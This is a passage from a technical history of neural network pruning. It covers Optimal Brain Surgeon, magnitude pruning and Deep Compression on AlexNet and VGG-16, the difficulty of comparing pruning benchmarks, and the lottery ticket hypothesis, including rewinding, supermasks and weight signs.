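### Pruning as a way to read a network

Hassibi and Stork wrote that their pruned network was simple enough for existing methods to recover the logical rules behind the data, but they did not report extracting the rules. They also wrote that Optimal Brain Surgeon might help answer the complaint that neural networks are unintelligible.

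Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, built a system on the same idea. It trained a network, pruned it, and then extracted rules of the form "if these attributes have these values, then this class". They thought it impossible to extract concise rules from a fully connected network because it has so many links.

Pruning was not necessary to extract compact rules for the MONK's problems. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun recovered such rules from the originally published weights. His method started from a proposed rule and used linear programming to check whether any input that met its conditions could produce the opposite answer. If none could, the rule was proved for that network. The method worked less well on a network that modelled a robot arm, where even 10,000 rules covered only 84.4% of the possible joint positions. Thrun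 doubted that compact rule sets would exist for every network.

In *Fast Network Pruning and Feature Extraction Using the Unit-OBS Algorithm*, Stahlberger and Riedmiller pruned a network for MONK-1 by deleting whole units first and single weights afterwards. They ended with 14 weights and perfect accuracy, as Hassibi and Stork had, but judged that the rule was easier to see in their network. Theirs used five of the 17 inputs, while the earlier network used six. Five is the minimum because comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$ takes two inputs for each, since the third value follows when the other two are absent, and checking $a_5$ takes one more. The order of the deletions therefore affected how readable the network was, although both networks had the same number of weights and computed the same function.

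### NETtalk and another group's 18,000 weights

The largest test used NETtalk, a task from Sejnowski and Rosenberg's *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). The network receives seven letters of text at a time and produces the phoneme, or speech sound, for the middle one. Their network had 203 inputs, 80 hidden units, 26 outputs and 18,629 parameters.

They had already noticed that such a network tolerates damage. The weights averaged 0.8 in size, and changing every weight by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction hardly affected performance. They estimated from this that each weight needed only about four bits of precision. They also found that a damaged network relearned much faster than it had originally learned.

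Hassibi and Stork trained a smaller version with 5,546 weights. It probably had the same inputs and outputs and 24 hidden units, which would give exactly that number of weights. Its test error was 5,259, in a unit they did not give. They pruned it to 2,438 weights, retrained it, and pruned it again to 1,560 weights, where the test error was 4,701. Overall, the number of weights fell by 72% and the error fell by 10.6%.

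Hassibi and Stork's abstract instead compares the 1,560 remaining weights with the 18,000 in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's network, which suggests a reduction of more than 90%. Vadera and Ameen's survey repeats this as a reduction "from 18000 to 1560". But most of that difference came from starting with a smaller network. The NETtalk result does show that a network can lose nearly three quarters of its weights and generalise better afterwards. However, unlike the results on XOR and the MONK's problems, it relied on a round of retraining, and Hassibi and Stork reported no other pruning method on this task, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the inverse Hessian.

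### Comparing the two methods on noisy data

A year later, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues (1993), in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, compared their method with Optimal Brain Damage on noisier problems. In the main test, a 64-weight network had to separate two overlapping classes of random points, with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. They retrained the network for 60 passes after each Optimal Brain Damage deletion, but did not retrain it when using Optimal Brain Surgeon.

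Optimal Brain Surgeon and Optimal Brain Damage gave roughly equal training error for the first few deletions. After that, training error was lower with Optimal Brain Surgeon until the 24th deletion, when the method began to do badly, probably because the quadratic approximation was no longer accurate. The difference was clearer in test error, which fell steadily with Optimal Brain Surgeon to its lowest point after 22 deletions, but moved irregularly and rose on average with Optimal Brain Damage.

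Stopping training at the point of lowest test error is a common way to avoid fitting noise. On a network trained this way, Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced the test error further, with the best result after deleting 17 weights, while Optimal Brain Damage gave no consistent improvement. A network that set control voltages in a photocopier had an error of 0.0124 before pruning. After pruning to 34 weights, the error was 0.012 with Optimal Brain Surgeon and 0.023 with Optimal Brain Damage.

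Hassibi and colleagues blamed the retraining, which they thought had fitted the network to the noise again. This is plausible, but the experiments changed both the rule for choosing which weights to remove and the way the remaining weights adapted. A run that chose weights with the 1989 formula and then applied the compensating update would have helped separate the two effects. The best stopping points also came from the test data, which makes the lowest errors look somewhat better than they would on fresh examples.

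*Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (Senthil and Chaudhuri, 2026) compared pruning methods under the same conditions, with a single cut and no retraining. The networks had learned eight tasks from neuroscience, such as holding a stimulus in memory. Senthil and Chaudhuri adapted Optimal Brain Surgeon to preserve the activity of a network's units instead of its score on a task. Averaged over cuts of 10% to 80% of the connections, this version retained about 11 percentage points more of the original performance than magnitude pruning. But with 80% removed, both methods were at or near chance.

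A third method, designed to resemble pruning in the brain, did better than either. It is more likely to remove a positive connection between two units if their activity rises and falls together, and it strengthens the connections that remain. Both ideas also appear in the three-weight example, but this method needs only the activity of the two connected units, not the inverse Hessian.

### The price of a single deletion

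Optimal Brain Surgeon soon became impractical as networks grew. The Hessian of the 5,546-weight NETtalk network has about 31 million entries, or half that if a program uses its symmetry. Doubling the number of weights quadruples the storage and the work for each deletion, and there are more weights to delete. Pruning a 316-weight network for classifying thyroid patients down to 28 weights took Stahlberger and Riedmiller 511 minutes on a workstation of the time.

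Hassibi and colleagues cut the computation about tenfold by keeping only the five directions in weight space along which the error curves least. The method then left 28, 27 and 11 weights on the three MONK's problems, compared with 14, 16 and 4 for the full version, so the interactions that the shortcut discarded evidently helped the full version remove more weights.

Deleting several weights for each inverse Hessian computed also saves work. Stahlberger and Riedmiller derived exact formulas for the increase in error and the compensating update when any chosen group of weights is deleted, but finding the best group means checking every possible combination. They therefore considered only groups consisting of all the outgoing connections of one unit, so that each step removed a whole unit. On the thyroid data, this cut the network to 41 weights in 76 minutes. Continuing with single deletions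 brought it to 24 weights after 137 minutes, with 98.5% test accuracy against 98.4% before pruning. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (2022) returned to the search over groups. It first chooses which weights to remove together by swapping candidates in and out, then adjusts the remaining weights as a separate problem.

More computing power can't remove the limits of the quadratic approximation. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, tested Optimal Brain Damage and found that low saliencies predicted the real damage fairly well at first. The predictions were worse in a partly pruned network, even after it was retrained and the saliencies were recalculated. Adjusting other weights to compensate for a deletion can make the approximation even less accurate, because the total change is larger. In the three-weight example, deleting weight 1 moves the weights a distance of 1, or 1.38 if weight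 2 is raised to compensate.

According to *ROSE* (2026), the repeated inversions in the original procedure require too much computation for large models, and SparseGPT uses approximations to apply the same update to language models.

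## Magnitude pruning and Deep Compression on AlexNet and VGG-16, 2015

By 2015, the networks that researchers wanted to shrink had tens of millions of weights. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, has 61 million. Its full Hessian would have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ entries and fill 15 petabytes at four bytes each, so Optimal Brain Surgeon was infeasible. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) returned to magnitude pruning and cut AlexNet to 6.7 million weights with no loss of accuracy.

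Optimal Brain Damage needs only the diagonal of the Hessian, so the size of the full matrix doesn't rule it out. Han and colleagues noted that second derivatives take extra computation, but they did not test the 1989 formula. They relied on retraining to repair the damage from removing the wrong weights. They probably lost little by doing so, since Laurent and colleagues later found that magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage performed almost equally well after retraining on networks that classify photographs.

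### Train, cut, retrain, repeat

The procedure is a loop:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. In each layer, delete every weight whose absolute value is below a threshold. The threshold is the standard deviation of the layer's weights times a chosen factor.
3. Retrain the remaining weights, starting from the values they already have.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when accuracy begins to fall.

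To set the thresholds, Han and colleagues pruned one layer at a time and measured how fast accuracy dropped. The first layer was the most sensitive, so they gave it the lowest threshold. They suspected it had less redundancy because its input has only the image's three colour channels.

Retraining needed some care. For AlexNet they used a hundredth of the original learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They also weakened dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, because a pruned network has less capacity to overfit. Their formula multiplies the dropout rate by the square root of the share of weights that remain, so a rate of 50% becomes 15% in a layer that keeps 9% of its weights. Giving the pruned layers new random weights worked less well than keeping the trained ones. (Resetting the weights to their original starting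 values is a different idea, which belongs to the later work on lottery tickets.)

They tested the loop on two digit classifiers and two ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the test error.

| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, digits | 267,000 | 22,000 | 1.64% | 1.59% |
| LeNet-5, digits | 431,000 | 36,000 | 0.80% | 0.77% |
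| AlexNet, photographs | 61 million | 6.7 million | 42.78% | 42.77% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 10.3 million | 31.50% | 31.34% |

In the smaller digit network, some of the deleted weights were close to useless. Its first layer connects every pixel of a 28 by 28 image to 300 units, and most of the surviving weights came from pixels near the centre, where the digits are. A pixel that is almost always blank contributes almost nothing, whatever its weights. Training does little to increase these weights, and weight decay shrinks them, so in this case a small magnitude is a good sign that a weight does not matter.

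### Twofold without retraining, ninefold with it

Han and colleagues could delete half of AlexNet's weights without retraining and lose no accuracy. With one round of pruning and retraining, they could delete 80%, a fivefold reduction. Repeating the process let them delete 89%, a ninefold reduction, but accuracy fell sharply at about tenfold.

Only the first of these figures describes the network as it was originally trained. About 30 million weights could be removed without changing the others, but the next 24 million could be removed only because the remaining weights changed. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, almost all the weights lay between −0.015 and 0.015 before pruning, with a peak at zero. After pruning and retraining, the remaining weights formed two groups on either side of zero and spread out to about ±0.025. Some of them evidently grew, as the remaining weights did in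 the earlier example of ten identical inputs.

The best penalty on large weights also depended on whether the network was retrained after pruning. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to a weight's absolute value, pushes more weights close to zero and gave better accuracy immediately after pruning. An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the weight's square, gave better accuracy after retraining.

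Training AlexNet took 75 hours on one GPU, and retraining the pruned version to restore its accuracy took another 173. Han and colleagues considered the extra time acceptable because a developer would prune a model only once, before releasing it.

### Most of the savings came from two layers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. The convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at many positions in the image, like the detectors in the 1989 digit reader. The fully connected layers have a separate weight for every pair of input and output. The table groups the layers by type, using the counts Han and colleagues report.

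| Layers | Weights | Share kept | Share of original computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 35,000 | 84% | 14.6% |
| Other four convolutional | 2.3 million | 35–38% | 77.4% |
| First two fully connected | 55 million | 9% | 7.5% |
| Last fully connected | 4 million | 25% | 0.6% |

About 97% of the weights deleted from AlexNet came from its fully connected layers. According to a 2019 MIT tutorial, pruning reduced the weights in those layers 9.9-fold and those in the convolutional layers 2.7-fold. The pattern was similar in VGG-16. One fully connected layer held 103 million of the network's 138 million weights, and pruning kept only 4% of that layer's weights, while the convolutional layers shrank about threefold.

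Deleting 89% of AlexNet's weights, a ninefold reduction, cut the arithmetic only about threefold, because the program uses each first-layer weight about 3,000 times per image but each fully connected weight only once. Part of that threefold saving comes from multiplications that a program can skip because the input is zero. Deleting the weights alone would reduce the arithmetic only about 2.4-fold.

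Earlier experiments had suggested that the fully connected layers were larger than necessary. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reported that AlexNet, when retrained from scratch without its second fully connected layer of about 17 million weights, had an error of 40.0%, compared with 40.5% for the full network. Removing the first two fully connected layers raised the error to 44.8%.

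But making layers smaller doesn't work as well as pruning them. Han and colleagues list a version of AlexNet with smaller layers that had 13.8 million weights and an error of 47.18%. The pruned network had half as many weights and an error of 42.77%. The large layers contained far more weights than the task needed, but keeping a useful selection of them worked better than using smaller layers.

### Deep Compression

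Han and colleagues wanted to run large networks on phones, where reading weights from memory uses most of the energy. On the chips they considered, fetching a 32-bit number from main memory took 640 picojoules, fetching it from a small on-chip memory took 5, and adding two such numbers took 0.9. A network that fits on the chip would therefore need far less energy to read its weights. *Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) added two further stages to pruning to make networks that small.

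The second stage makes many weights share one value. The program sorts each layer's weights into clusters of similar size and replaces every weight with the value at the centre of its cluster. It then stores a short table of these shared values and, for each weight, an index that says which one to use. In their example, a layer with four inputs and four outputs has 16 weights of 32 bits each, or 512 bits. With four shared values, each index takes two bits, and the compression is

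$$\frac{16\times32}{16\times2+4\times32}=\frac{512}{160}=3.2$$

In a large layer, the table of shared values takes up almost no space. AlexNet's fully connected layers use 32 shared values, so a five-bit index replaces each 32-bit weight, which compresses the weights nearly 6.4 times. Training continues after the clustering. The program adds up the gradients of all the weights in a cluster and uses the total to update their shared value.

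The initial positions of the cluster centres affect accuracy. Centres picked at random from the weights mostly land among the many small weights, so the few large ones are poorly represented. Spacing the centres evenly between the smallest and largest weight worked best in nearly every test.

Han and colleagues recorded the positions of the remaining weights by storing the gap from each one to the next, using four bits per gap in AlexNet. When a gap was too long for four bits, they inserted an extra zero and counted the rest of the gap from there. Positions still took up about half the space in the compressed networks.

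The last stage is Huffman coding, a standard lossless method that gives more frequent symbols shorter codes. It saves a further 20–30% because some shared values and some gaps are much more common than others.

| Stage | Size of AlexNet | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 MB | 42.78% |
| After pruning, not counting positions | 27 MB | 42.77% |
| With shared values and positions | 8.9 MB | 42.78% |
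| With Huffman coding | 6.9 MB | 42.78% |

Deep Compression shrank AlexNet 35-fold and VGG-16 49-fold, the latter from 552 to 11.3 MB. Pruning and value sharing hardly interfered with each other. Either one alone began to reduce AlexNet's accuracy when it took the network below 8% of its original size, but together they reached about 3% without loss of accuracy.

Pruned networks did not always run faster. On a desktop GPU, pruning cut the time for AlexNet's largest layer from 542 microseconds to 135 when processing one image at a time, but raised it from 20 microseconds per image to 95 in batches of 64. A batch lets the GPU reuse each weight it has fetched, so memory is no longer the bottleneck, and the irregular positions of the remaining weights slow the arithmetic.

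Han's group designed a chip called EIE to run compressed networks directly. *Efficient methods and hardware for deep learning* (Han, 2017) reports that it was 13 times as fast as a GPU and 3,400 times as energy-efficient. Pruning was only part of the reason, since the chip also skipped inputs that were zero and used four-bit shared weights (Han, Liu and colleagues, *Retrospective*, 2023).

### Networks with less to spare

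AlexNet's ninefold reduction might reflect AlexNet's design more than a general property of neural networks. In *SqueezeNet*, Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) designed a network with no fully connected layers and only 1.25 million weights. Its accuracy was 57.5%, compared with AlexNet's 57.2%, so even after pruning, AlexNet had five times as many weights as this task required. They pruned SqueezeNet in the same way to 421,000 weights, a threefold reduction, which is close to what the convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 had allowed. An O'Reilly article reports that the full Deep Compression procedure reduced networks with large fully connected layers by 35 to 49 times, but SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet by about 10 times.

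Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, asked whether a developer should prune a large network or simply train a small one. They pruned during training, raising the sparsity along a curve that is steep at first and then flattens:

$$s=s_{\text{final}}\left(1-(1-p)^3\right)$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of the pruning period that has passed. With a final sparsity of 80%, the network is already 70% sparse halfway through. The idea is to prune quickly while there are many redundant weights and slowly once few remain. In one run towards 87.5% sparsity, accuracy nearly collapsed, but with continued training it recovered almost as quickly as it had fallen.

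One of their test networks was MobileNet, which its designers made compact for phones. It has 4.21 million weights and an accuracy of 70.6%. The table compares pruned versions with narrower, unpruned versions that have about as many nonzero weights.

| Narrower network | Accuracy | Pruned network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.57 million weights | 68.4% | 2.13 million (50% sparsity) | 69.5% |
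| 1.32 million | 63.7% | 1.09 million (75%) | 67.7% |
| 0.46 million | 50.6% | 0.46 million (90%) | 61.8% |

MobileNet lost 1.1 points of accuracy at 50% sparsity and 8.8 points at 90%, whereas AlexNet had lost nothing at 89%. Evidently, a network with fewer spare weights can't be pruned as much without losing accuracy. But the pruned networks were more accurate than the narrower ones at every size, even when Zhu and Gupta counted the space needed to store the positions of the remaining weights.

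The advantage also held for a language model of the time, a recurrent network with 66 million weights. At 90% sparsity it had 6.6 million weights and a perplexity of 80.2, while an unpruned model with 19.8 million weights had a perplexity of 83.4. These models kept training during pruning. Magnitude pruning does far worse on today's large language models when they are not retrained.

### Magnitude pruning against more elaborate methods

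By 2019, papers on several newer methods had reported better results than magnitude pruning, mostly on small image collections. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared magnitude pruning with two of these methods, variational dropout and $L_0$ regularisation, on larger tasks in more than 4,000 experiments. Variational dropout learns how much random noise each weight can tolerate and removes the weights that tolerate the most. $L_0$ regularisation gives every weight a gate that can close and penalises the number of gates left open. The experiments used ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, and a Transformer (the design behind current language models), trained to translate English into German.

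On the Transformer, the two newer methods were slightly better at low and middle sparsities, and magnitude pruning was best at high sparsity. In hundreds of runs on ResNet-50, $L_0$ regularisation produced either a network with no zeros or one that guessed at random. Variational dropout at first matched or beat magnitude pruning there, but Gale and colleagues found that this was mainly because of how the methods spread pruning across layers, rather than how they scored individual weights. Their magnitude pruning removed the same share of weights from every layer, while variational dropout learned to keep more in the first and last layers. ResNet-50's first layer holds only 0.037% of the network's weights, so removing 98% of that layer left just 188.

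They then left the first layer unpruned, limited the last layer to 80% sparsity and trained for one and a half times as long. With these changes, magnitude pruning beat variational dropout at all but the highest sparsities. ResNet-50 reached 76.52% accuracy at 80% sparsity, compared with 76.69% before pruning, and Hoefler and colleagues give 75.2% for 90% sparsity. The comparison somewhat favors the pruned network, because the unpruned one did not get the extra training. Still, removing four-fifths of the weights with almost no loss of accuracy is a stronger result than the one for AlexNet, since ResNet-50 has no comparable block of oversized layers.

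In the Transformer experiments, Gale and colleagues also tried deleting weights at random during training. This did worse than the other methods, but they were surprised at how reasonable the results were and thought they might reflect the model's ability to recover from damage. Random deletion without retraining had ruined the 1989 digit reader. A network that loses weights while it trains can adapt its computation to the weights that remain, so it matters less which ones are removed.

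Vadera and Ameen describe a 2016 method that improved on magnitude pruning by letting deleted weights return if they become important after others are removed. It reduced AlexNet more than 17-fold.

### Why the published numbers are hard to compare

In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 papers to find out which pruning methods were best, but concluded that they could not tell from the literature. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, and the most common pairing, VGG-16 on ImageNet, appeared in only 22 papers. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method, and another quarter compared theirs with only one.

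Published counts of the arithmetic operations in an unpruned AlexNet ranged from 371 million to the 1.5 billion reported by Han and colleagues. Counting multiplications and additions separately would explain a twofold difference, but not a fourfold one. Many papers also reported accuracy differences of well under one percentage point without saying how much the results varied between runs.

Blalock and colleagues then pruned more than 800 networks under controlled conditions. Magnitude pruning usually beat a rule that multiplies each weight by its gradient, and random pruning was the worst, but the order of the methods could change with the network and the sparsity. In one case, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended with accuracies of 88% and 61%. The results also depended on the starting network. When they trained the same architecture twice with different learning rates,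 ranking weights across the whole network beat ranking them within each layer on one copy, but the two rules did about equally well on the other.

Some findings were consistent despite these problems. Many methods can remove a large share of a network's weights with little or no loss of accuracy, and a sparse network usually does better than a dense one with the same number of weights. Pruning helps inefficient designs the most. A pruned network sometimes outperforms the original but rarely outperforms a network with a better design, as the comparison between AlexNet and SqueezeNet suggests.

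How researchers retrain a pruned network can matter as much as which weights they remove. Blalock and colleagues collected published results for ResNet-50 and found that they differed nearly as much between versions of magnitude pruning as between different pruning rules. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) identifies the learning rate during retraining as one cause. Several papers had used poor settings, and a larger learning rate alone could noticeably improve a pruned network. A new method can therefore appear better than magnitude pruning only because its developers retrained the network better.

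## Lottery tickets: retraining pruned networks from their starting weights

The pruned networks that Han and colleagues retrained inherited both a mask and a set of trained values from the large network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, separated the two. They kept the mask but reset each remaining weight to the random value it had before any training:

1. Give a network random starting weights and record them.
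2. Train it.
3. Remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each layer (10% in the output layer).
4. Reset the other weights to their recorded starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network is small enough, then train it one last time.

Frankle and Carbin first tried this on the 266,000-weight digit classifier that Han and colleagues had also pruned. After seven rounds of pruning, 21% of the weights remained, and the pruned network reached its lowest loss on held-back examples 38% sooner than the full one. The pruned network's accuracy fell below the original's only after 16 rounds, when about 2.9% of the weights (some 7,700) were left. As a control, they kept the same masks but gave the remaining weights new random starting values. Those networks fell below the original accuracy when 21% of the weights remained.

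From this they proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network with random weights contains a small subnetwork that can match the large one's accuracy when trained alone, from the same starting weights, in no more steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its connections happened to draw starting weights that let it train well. These weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so their advantage was not just that they started close to their final values.

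The procedure can't identify a ticket before training, since the 7,700-weight mask comes from 16 complete training runs. Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but didn't test, that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork. This is a much stronger claim than that a subnetwork can learn alone, which could be true even if the full network doesn't learn that way.

### When fresh random weights do as well

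In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) questioned whether a pruned network gains anything from inherited weights. They pruned large networks and retrained them as usual, then trained the same pruned networks from new random weights. One run from random weights made as many passes through the data as the large network's training. Another made more passes to use a similar amount of computation, because a pruned network needs less arithmetic per example.

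For structured pruning, the fresh weights did as well or better in nearly every case. Pruning individual weights gave mixed results. The table shows accuracy in per cent and counts sparsity over the convolutional layers only. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Network and images | Sparsity | Unpruned | Inherited weights | Fresh weights | Fresh weights, longer training |
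|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 93.50 | 93.34 | 93.21 | 93.63 |
| DenseNet-BC-100, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 95.24 | 94.19 | 92.91 | 93.44 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 60% | 73.37 | 73.63 | 71.50 | 73.42 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

The mask was enough for VGG-19, but ResNet-50 lost more than a point of accuracy without its inherited weights, even with longer training. Later work also weakened the result for structured pruning. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that inherited weights give higher accuracy there too if the retraining lasts longer and uses a better learning-rate schedule. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found that inherited weights generally did better, by a wide margin on ImageNet.

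Liu and colleagues also tested the lottery ticket procedure itself. They removed 80% of VGG-16's weights in one step and retrained the network on CIFAR-10. At the usual learning rate of 0.1, it reached 93.74% accuracy from its original starting weights and 93.72% from new random ones. At a rate of 0.01, it reached 92.75% and 92.07%. So the original weights helped only at the lower rate, where both networks were less accurate. Liu and colleagues suggested that small steps leave the weights near where they began, so the starting values influence the result more.

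Frankle and Carbin had met the same problem on VGG-19, where their tickets did no better than fresh weights at a learning rate of 0.1. Raising the rate gradually over the first 10,000 steps, a technique called warmup, restored the advantage, and the network then kept its accuracy with as little as 1.5% of its weights. They agreed that fresh weights suffice for this network up to 80% sparsity, but argued that the starting values matter beyond that.

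### Resetting to an early training step

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) ran the comparison at much higher sparsities in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one digit classifier and of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with two different schedules.

| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Mask and starting weights | Mask and fresh weights | Random mask |
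|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| VGG-16 with warmup | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |

In the digit classifier, the mask and the starting weights each contributed less than a point. In standard VGG-16, the mask still helped, but the starting weights added nothing. ResNet-50 on ImageNet also failed the test, scoring 2.4 points below the full network.

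Frankle and colleagues traced these failures to randomness in training, which presents the examples in a different order each time and often alters them slightly. They trained a network to step $k$, copied it, and trained the two copies to the end with different random orders, which gave final weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. Then they blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions $\alpha$ and measured how far the error $E$ rose along the way:

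$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\tfrac12\big(E(W_1)+E(W_2)\big)$$

If the rise is near zero, both copies have ended in the same low-error region, and the network was stable at step $k$. The digit classifier was stable from the start. Copies of the larger networks, trained at their standard settings and separated at step zero, ended so far apart that some of the blends did no better than random guessing.

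The larger networks became stable soon after training began. Pruned ResNet-20 was stable after 0.8% of training, pruned VGG-16 after 1.6% and pruned ResNet-50 after 5.5%. Frankle and colleagues used a method called rewinding, which resets the remaining weights to their values at about those steps instead of their starting values. The pruned networks then matched the full ones.

The original hypothesis was about random starting weights, but rewinding resets the subnetwork to weights the full network reached after training for a while. Frankle and colleagues therefore switched from calling these subnetworks "winning tickets" to calling them "matching." For larger networks, the evidence supports the weaker claim that a small subnetwork can finish the training alone once the large network has begun it.

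Their results also help explain the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. A randomly pruned VGG-16 can match the full network as long as more than 16.8% of the weights remain, so a test at 80% sparsity, with 20% remaining, can hardly distinguish a good starting point from a bad one. ResNet-20 has about a fiftieth as many weights, and random pruning works only while more than 80% of them remain.

In *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021), Ma, Yuan and colleagues objected that many tickets had matched original networks that had been poorly trained. The table shows their results, in per cent, for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate of 0.005.

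| Passes through the data | Full network | Original starting weights | Fresh weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| 160 | 89.6 | 87.4 | 82.9 |

With longer training, the full network outperformed its ticket. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%, far above either. Ma and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, in which a ticket must come close to the best accuracy the full network reaches at any learning rate and clearly beat both fresh weights and a small dense network. None of the networks they tested, from ResNet-20 to ResNet-50, clearly met it. Most of those trained on small datasets met a looser standard, in which the ticket matches a full network trained at the same learning rate, but none of those trained on ImageNet did.

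Starting weights can still matter a great deal. In these runs, pruned networks retrained from their starting weights scored at least 4.5 points higher than those retrained from fresh weights. But the advantage appeared under training conditions that a developer who wanted the best network would not choose.

### Supermasks: learning by deletion alone

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied a ticket's mask to the random starting weights without training them. An untrained digit classifier gets about 10% of digits right by chance, but with the mask it got nearly 40%. They used the name "supermask" for a mask that raises an untrained network's accuracy above chance.

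Pruning can have this effect because it changes the function a network computes. Suppose three connections carry the same value into a unit, with random weights of 0.7, −0.4 and 0.2. Keeping all three gives a total weight of 0.5. Deleting the last one gives 0.3, which might be the total the task requires. The eight possible masks give eight different totals, and ten such connections have 1,024 possible masks.

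Magnitude pruning tends to make useful deletions of this kind. Weights that end up small have often shrunk during training, so setting them to zero moves them further in the direction training was taking them. Zhou and colleagues tested this by freezing the removed weights at their starting values instead of at zero. The retrained networks did worse, except at very high sparsities. When they froze at zero only the removed weights that had moved towards zero, and froze the other removed weights at their starting values, the networks did at least as well as ordinary tickets.

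They then chose masks specifically for untrained networks. Keeping only the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign gave 80% accuracy on digits and 24% on CIFAR-10. Replacing each kept weight with a constant of the same sign raised accuracy to 86% and 41%.

Finally, they trained the mask. They gave each weight an adjustable score that set its probability of being kept, and trained only the scores. When they replaced the random weights with constants and scaled up the kept weights to make up for the missing ones, the best masks reached 98.0% accuracy on digits and 76.5% on CIFAR-10. Training the weights of the same networks normally gave 97.7% and 78.3%.

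The effect also occurs in larger networks. According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), an untrained Wide ResNet-50 contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. The paper also describes a proof that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork approximating any given smaller network.

In a supermask, everything the network has learned about the task is in the choice of which weights to keep. A mask found using training data is therefore part of the solution. If a pruned network performs well, some of that performance may come from the pruning itself rather than from anything the remaining weights could do beforehand.

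However, the mask and starting weights may not determine which neuron represents which features. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied toy networks whose features they could read from the weights. After retraining, a ticket often represented the same family of features in a different neuron (a different row of the weight matrix).

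### Signs, and the weights needed only for learning

Zhou and colleagues also asked which property of the starting weights a ticket needs. In their small networks, new random weights worked about as well as the original ones if each kept its original sign. Even setting all the remaining weights in a layer to the same size worked, as long as they kept their original signs. They suggested that training can easily change a weight's size but can't easily move it through zero.

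Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, and Learning Rate Rewinding*, proved a version of this for a single neuron with output $a\max(wx,0)$ trained to learn $\max(x,0)$. It succeeds only if $a$ and $w$ both start out positive, which has a one in four chance of happening with random signs. If $w$ is negative, the neuron outputs zero whenever $x$ is positive, so it gets no gradient from the examples where the target is nonzero.

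Extra inputs can help the neuron learn the function even though they are useless for computing it. They switch the neuron on for some examples in which $x$ is positive, even if $w$ is negative, so training can push $w$ through zero. Training also shrinks the extra weights, so magnitude pruning removes them. If the remaining weights keep their trained values, the neuron succeeds whenever $a$ started positive, which is half the time. Resetting them to their starting values brings back any wrong sign, so the chance of success returns to one in four.

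Larger networks behave similarly. Gadhikar and Burkholz compared rewinding with a method from *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020), which keeps the trained weights after each cut and resets only the learning-rate schedule. With this method, most sign changes came in the early rounds, while the network still had many weights, and the signs then stayed largely fixed. Rewound networks kept switching signs. When Gadhikar and Burkholz gave them the mask and signs learned by the other method, they matched its accuracy, even though their weight magnitudes were still reset each round.

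Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find a Winning Sign*, transferred a mask and its signs to networks with new random weights. At first this failed, because the networks also depended on their normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers and have a few trained parameters. They then changed the pruning procedure so that the mask and signs would work without those parameters. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet in per cent. The unpruned network's accuracy is 75.26.

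| What the pruned network starts from | 27% of weights kept | 14% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 75.11 | 74.58 |
| Mask and signs from the standard procedure, new random sizes | 73.20 | 71.94 |
| Mask and signs from the changed procedure, new random sizes | 74.65 | 73.65 |

The mask and signs therefore preserved most of what the pruned network needed to relearn the task. The main comparisons don't include the new mask with random signs, so part of the improvement may come from a better mask. The signs also came from a network that had trained at full size, so the result isn't evidence that the random starting weights contained a good ticket.

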